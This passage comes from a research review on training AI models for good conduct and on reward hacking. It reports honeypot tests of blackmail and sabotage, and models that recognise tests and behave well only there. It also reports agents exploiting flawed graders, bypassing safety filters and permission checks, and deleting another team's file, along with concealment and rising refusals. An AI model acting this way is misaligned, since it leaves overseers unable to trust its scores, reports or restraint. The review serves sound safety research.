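A developer can make conduct training more varied in two ways. The first is to cover more kinds of decisions. A coding assistant might practise what to do if it could avoid being shut down, if it gained access to systems it doesn't need, or if it started to doubt its instructions. Without this practice, the developer has to hope that politeness on small tasks will extend to such decisions. The second is to vary details of the context that should make no difference, such as the length of the conversation, the industry or the tools available. Developers of image recognition do the same when they vary the lighting so that a network learns to ignore it.

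In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They then tested it with honeypots, fictional situations in which the model can achieve a goal through blackmail, research sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and measured how often it did so.

| Added training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
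| Similar honeypots in which the assistant refuses the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots in which it also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice chats, the user has to make the difficult decision and the assistant takes no action. Training on these chats worked as well as 28 times as much training on honeypots, although the chats looked much less like the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on close copies of a test can suppress the symptom without fixing the underlying problem, making the problem harder to find.

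Widening the contexts had a smaller effect. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions the request didn't need to simple chat environments and varied the instructions more, but kept the user's message the same. Behaviour on the honeypots improved somewhat faster with reinforcement learning on this mix than on the plain chats.

The largest differences in these experiments came from the quality of the answers. The second and third rows of the table use the same kind of situation, but their misconduct rates differ by a factor of five. Leaving out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles raised the rate from 1% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that diversity is important, but judging by these figures, a varied set of mediocre examples would probably have achieved little.

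### Does good conduct spread like bad conduct?

A little training in good conduct might make a model broadly better, just as training in cheating can make it broadly worse. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with realistic conversations in twelve domains, and rewarded the model for showing fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They trained another model on the normal mix alone, using the same amount of compute.

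The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 outside tests of conduct, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Gains were statistically significant on 30 tests and losses on three. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran a narrower version in which the added 5% came only from conversations about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. It even cheated less on impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. Its score for good conduct on those tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which still leaves a lot of cheating.

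They also tested whether the conversations alone explained the improvement. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness, and it did no better than the baseline on any of ten representative tests. The model rewarded for good conduct improved significantly on seven of the ten. Varied training material is therefore not enough if the scorer doesn't reward the right behavior.

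The health result shows that good conduct can spread to unfamiliar tasks, but also that a developer may not need twelve domains to achieve this. Jagadeesh and colleagues report different sets of tests for the two versions, so comparing their averages doesn't show whether twelve domains work better than one. Evidence is mixed on the related problem of training models to detect misconduct. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), adding more diverse training examples improved detection of scheming but did not reliably improve detection elsewhere.

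Good conduct learned in chat can also carry over to agents. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter model write its own ethical dilemmas, based on a document describing how it should behave. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether the assistant had permission to do something, which changed the right answer. The pairs therefore distinguish good conduct from blanket refusal or compliance, either of which gets one dilemma in each pair wrong. The model was trained only on single chat exchanges. Yet in a test where an email agent facing replacement could resort to blackmail or worse, the misconduct rate fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The score for compliance with harmful tool-use requests fell less, from 22.6 to 14.8.

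This seems to conflict with MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose chat-based training did not generalize to agentic tasks. However, their model had first learned to cheat as an agent, while the one in *SIGMA* had not. The dilemmas in *SIGMA* and the advice chats at Anthropic also both present a hard decision and give reasons for resolving it one way, which standard chat training rarely does. If that explains the different results, training on a wider range of decisions matters more than matching the format of the tasks the model will do.

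Training in good conduct doesn't always generalize, though. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, trained a small model on safe answers to only one type of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer in other categories too, including ones they had removed from the training data. But of the four sets of ethical principles they tried, the one that worked best after broad training wasn't always the one that carried over best from narrow training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AI systems, before the later stages of training, led to roughly the same conduct in realistic chat and agent tests as training it on documents about badly behaved ones.

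Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models documents that explained certain cheese preferences by different values, affordability for one model and support for America for the other. Both models then trained on identical chats about cheese, and each generalised towards the value in its documents.

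Evans expects good conduct to spread much as bad conduct does, but he notes that almost any kind of misalignment is bad, whereas developers want one particular kind of alignment nearly all the time. With a billion users, serious misconduct in one case out of a thousand would affect many people. An average improvement of nine points falls far short of the reliability developers want.

### Tests that the model can recognise

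In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason, before acting, about written rules against secretly deceiving people. They then tested it in more than 180 environments that differed from its training. The rate of covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information, fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is one of the largest reductions on record, though some serious cases remained.

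The difficulty is that the models often remarked in their reasoning that somebody was probably testing them. Schoen and colleagues found that this belief itself affected behaviour: models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were in a test and more when they didn't. A simple model, made up for this report, illustrates why that matters. Suppose a system recognises a share r of tests, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves at a rate m whenever it thinks the situation is real. The tests will then show a rate of

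m(1 − r)

A fall from 13% to 0.4% could mean that m fell by a factor of about 32, or that m stayed at 13% while r rose from 0 to 97%. Neither extreme is likely, but the measured rate alone doesn't show how much of the fall came from a lower m.

This is also the main objection to training conduct on a wider range of decisions. Situations in which an assistant could seize control or escape shutdown are rare in ordinary use, so invented ones tend to look artificial. A model trained on many of them may learn to recognize tests and behave well only there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the usual example. Kutasov and colleagues write that it and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate came close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites Anthropic's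 finding that the share of cases in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Other parts of its training may have contributed, so the case is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it.

A model that suspects a test whenever a decision is unusual and important might also behave well when such a decision is real, but this is unreliable because a more capable model should get better at telling tests from real decisions. Researchers can also vary the form of the scenarios or make them more ordinary, as with the advice chats, though this can't remove the problem completely. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some tasks are recognizable as tests because a model could reasonably doubt that anyone would already trust it with such high stakes.

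*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Golechha and colleagues found hints that awareness of a test changed the behavior of a small open model that had learned to hack. Telling the model it was in a test reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave well did, but they tested only two models and the differences were small.

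Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to address the problem with data from real use, which gives a model less reason to suspect a test. They based 16 of their 53 tests on such data, and the model trained for good conduct still did better on 14 of those 16. Its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real data might leave less room for improvement, but the gap could also arise because some of the gain came from the model recognising tests.

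### Conduct has a scorer too

A model can learn to satisfy whatever scores its conduct, as it can any other scorer, and the easiest way may be to refuse. In the OpenAI experiment, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on conduct tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on cases where neither refused, and the conduct-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Caution doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement, though the scorer evidently rewarded it.

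A model used to judge conduct can also misjudge it. When Kutasov and colleagues used the preference model from Anthropic's regular training to select good honeypot examples, the results were worse than with a language model instructed to check for the bait. They think the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

*SIGMA* gives a clearer comparison because it scores every answer both on agreement with the general document on behaviour and on criteria written for the particular dilemma. Training on the general score alone made the model more willing to carry out harmful requests, raising its harm score from 22.6 to 26.7. Training on the specific criteria alone lowered the harm score to 16.1 but did little to reduce misconduct by the email agent. Multiplying the two scores, so that an answer has to do well on both, worked better than using either alone.

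But the same model writes the dilemmas and the criteria, grades the answers and learns from the grades. If it wrongly treats some form of deception as harmless, it can leave that deception out of its criteria and approve it in its answers, and a second score from the same model won't correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues relied on outside tests to show that the training had worked, which is better than relying on the model's own grades, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that does this by accident, because it has overfitted to features of the tests, from one that does it to serve another aim. Both models behave identically in the tests, so adding more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them.

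Rewards from other scorers can also work against conduct training. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it. They say developers also need to make the rewards on those tasks consistent with the conduct they want.

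## Observations from large training runs and deployed agents

Keeping rewards consistent with the intended behavior gets harder as a training mix grows, because someone has to write and check a scorer for every new environment. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how often rewards failed to match the intended behavior in a run with 147 environments, whose tasks ranged from repairing software to forecasting and writing a compiler from scratch. Copies of a 120-billion-parameter language model worked in teams of up to nine agents, and training reinforced each agent according to the team's total reward.

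### Faults in 147 environments

The researchers audited the environments before training and every one to three days during it. Each round covered 10,000 to 100,000 work sessions. They looked for suspicious actions, such as opening a grader's files, and for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what they actually did. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They first noticed many kinds of fault in the training records rather than in code review.

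Some fixes dealt with crashes or tasks that nobody could solve. The table lists the faults that let agents earn reward without doing the task properly. A repository can count towards several rows.

| Fault | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Feedback names the hidden tests | 60 |
| Reward for constant answers | A program that rejects every input scores well | 16 |
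| Delegation | A program meant to be written from scratch calls an existing one | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The project's history contains the finished repair | 14 |
| Badly designed rewards | Reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the outputs for known inputs | 2 |

Zarov and colleagues group faults by mechanism and don't count how many occurred in only one environment. Still, a few weaknesses in their table appear to be very common. If each repository holds one environment, about 40% of the environments leaked reference answers. Ten environments from the same pool would then include about four that leak answers, and the full 147 include 60. Adding environments therefore adds flawed scorers in proportion. A broad mix of environments dilutes the reward for storing a table of compiler outputs, which is useless almost everywhere else, but not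 the reward for searching the feedback for answers.

Some of the leaks were in environments that anyone can use. In the open MiMo coding environment, 519 of 2,698 tasks still contained the finished implementation. If separate companies add such an environment for variety without repairing it, they could train their models on the same exploit.

Ordinary grading mistakes seem less dangerous. The researchers fixed swapped arguments, wrong reference answers and similar errors in 34 repositories, and such errors should mostly cancel across a broad mix. But the researchers warn that a false score of zero often depends on what the agent did. For example, a memory limit might end sessions in which an agent tests its work thoroughly, and the environment would record a zero. If many environments have the same limit, errors that look independent are partly shared, and training discourages thorough testing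 in all of those environments. Failures that ended sessions affected 49 repositories.

### Exploits that survive a repair

Agents could mostly exploit the constant-answer faults without tampering. In one environment, agents wrote a graphics driver, and in 93% of the visible test cases for compiling small graphics programs, the correct result was a failed compilation. A driver that rejected every program earned about 80% of each of the three best scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. This is an extremal failure because the score presumably distinguished good drivers from bad ones among honest attempts, but stopped doing so when agents submitted a driver that compiled nothing.

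One remedy is to subtract what a guesser would earn. For tests that ask whether an input is valid, the researchers used Youden's J:

J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

A program that rejects everything gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A program that ignores the input and accepts with probability q gets q + (1 − q) − 1, which is also 0 on average. One cryptography environment used a cruder remedy and multiplied the two shares. A constant answer then gets nothing, but flipping a coin still gets a quarter of the credit. In a simulation, a coin-flipping program would have scored about 12,200 in this environment, eight times the score of a partial but genuine implementation.

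Agents also got around a check designed to catch lookup tables. The compiler environment graded submissions on altered copies of its test programs that differed from the originals only in names and spacing. One agent stored the correct outputs under a key that ignored both. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best legitimate compiler. When the researchers also altered the programs' structure, the table failed on 98.6% of them. Because the table ignored exactly what the original check varied, this case is closer to adversarial failure than most, although the agent may have found the exploit by trial and error.

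When one exploit was blocked, agents often found another. After the researchers removed finished repairs from the project histories in a set of coding tasks, 24 of 66 audited sessions downloaded the code or the repair from the internet. These sessions averaged a score of 0.58, while the rest averaged 0.05. When honest success is so rare, training strongly reinforces a successful exploit. The model may have learned a general habit of looking for existing solutions, or it may have discovered each new exploit in turn. The audits can't distinguish these explanations because the model kept training in the environments where the exploits appeared.

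Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, provides more informative evidence because it covers environments the model had not trained in. Some training environments in which the model operates a computer accidentally rewarded guessing login credentials, and related reward hacking then appeared in computer-use environments held out from training. This agrees with the controlled experiments in which an exploit learned on a number puzzle carried over to programming. However, it shows spread only within computer use and doesn't establish that a narrower training mix would have led to less spread. Anthropic audited the whole computer-use mix and removed the affected environments from future runs.

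Training in many flawed environments did not visibly turn the Avalon model against its overseers. At every stage that Zarov and colleagues tested, at least 99% of the agents asked to sign a falsified safety report refused. Anthropic's production reinforcement-learning study, by contrast, found sabotage after a model learned to cheat. That model could keep cheating, whereas Zarov and colleagues kept closing loopholes. However, the Avalon agents became less likely to report problems to humans in two of three test scenarios. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

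### When cheating changes the measurement

Exploitable scorers also make it hard to measure what a broadly trained system can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

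| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long and informative tasks, because every attempt at them involved cheating. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it believes the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure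 it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6.

METR also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Sol is not an isolated case. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, cites a METR assessment of agents from several companies in which 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. If a developer trained on such tasks and rewarded every apparent success, about one in six rewarded runs would reinforce cheating.

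### Comparing hacking rates between models

Developers now publish hacking rates in their system cards, the documents that accompany new models, but they measure those rates with very different tests. Some tests use coding problems that are impossible to solve honestly, while others count hacks in ordinary training, where honest success is often possible. The same model could have a rate of 40% on impossible problems and 1% in training, and that difference would not be evidence of progress.

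*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares two models' hacking rates on the same impossible tasks, with and without a prompt that discourages hacking.

| Impossible tasks | Prompt discourages hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
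| Computer use | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less in all four cases, and the differences were largest when the prompt discouraged hacking. This suggests the newer model followed that instruction better, which matters for a developer who can state the goal clearly. It still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems with that prompt. Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the computer-use tasks when the prompt discouraged hacking, which could be noise or an unwanted effect of the prompt.

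Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 had a rate of successful cheating in training environments at or near the lowest of any recent model. The table uses a different measure, so this result can't be added to it. A low rate of successful cheating may mean that the model tried less often, that it tried and failed, or that Anthropic had closed more loopholes. Published numbers can also be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the results for an impossible-tasks test in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

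Outside testers can at least give every company's models the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares 20 models by their average rate of cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

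All of these are general-purpose models, so broad training evidently guarantees neither a low rate nor a high one. Small differences between models mean little. A model that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, averages 0.8%. If it cheats in every run of that scenario, it averages 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for almost all of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

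Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than score manipulation. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a large file that another team was using. Deleting the file helps with the stated task but harms the other team, and the agent need not be trying to fool a scorer.

### Agents at work

Agents in ordinary use usually have no tests to cheat on, but some still work around restrictions. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model bypassed safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model seemed to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue its own aim. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes further cases,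 from tests and internal work, in which Claude did more than it should have. The company says their real-world impact was minimal.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 security incident at the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly motivated to understand how their evaluation scored them.

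An agent's habit of getting past obstacles could come from training that rewarded finished tasks regardless of how the agent finished them. It could also come from persistence combined with a poor grasp of what the user would permit. The observations fit both explanations, but only the first would be a product of Goodhart's law.

### Breadth, capability and the cases nobody finds

Attributing any of this to breadth is difficult because breadth and capability grow together. Suppose that a model's hacking rate h depends on the breadth b of its training and on its capability c:

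h = a + βb + γc

Suppose also that each unit of breadth adds κ units of capability, so that c = κb. Then

h = a + (β + γκ)b

Observers who compare models can estimate only the sum β + γκ. In an invented example, each doubling of the number of tasks lowers the hacking rate by 2 percentage points at fixed capability, but also adds one unit of capability, which raises the rate by 3 points because the model finds more exploits. The observed rate then rises by 1 point per doubling, so breadth appears harmful even though it directly reduces hacking. Conversely, if more capable models hack less because they can solve more tasks honestly, breadth could appear to reduce hacking even when its direct effect is zero.

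Separating the two effects would require a narrowly trained system that is as capable as the broad ones. No such system exists for general-purpose work, partly because broad training is how developers obtain that capability. Observing a single run over time doesn't separate the effects either. During the Avalon run, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. By then the model had seen more tasks, but it had also received more optimisation, and the researchers had repaired many of its environments. Developers may also change the conduct training between one commercial model and the next.

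The known cases are also a selected sample. METR's collection of 44 incidents comes from public reports, private company reports and METR's own tests, so it depends on who was looking and what they chose to disclose. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its test environment, and then that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Any count made before that discovery would have missed the Fable 5 incident. Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught this and other recent incidents.

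Ecologists estimate how many animals they have missed by comparing two separate counts, and the same method could apply here. If internal monitoring finds A cases, outside testers find B, and C cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = A × B / C

If the internal group finds 40 cases and the external group finds 20, with 5 found by both, the estimated total is 160, of which the two groups have found 55. This assumes that the groups search independently. If both tend to notice the same obvious cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any cases that neither group can recognise.

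A falling rate of detected hacking could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. Mythos 5.1 cheats successfully in training at one of the lowest rates on record, but it is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this skill as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR may become more concerned if future models show much less misconduct, since those models might have learned to evade detection. It adds that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal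 systems.
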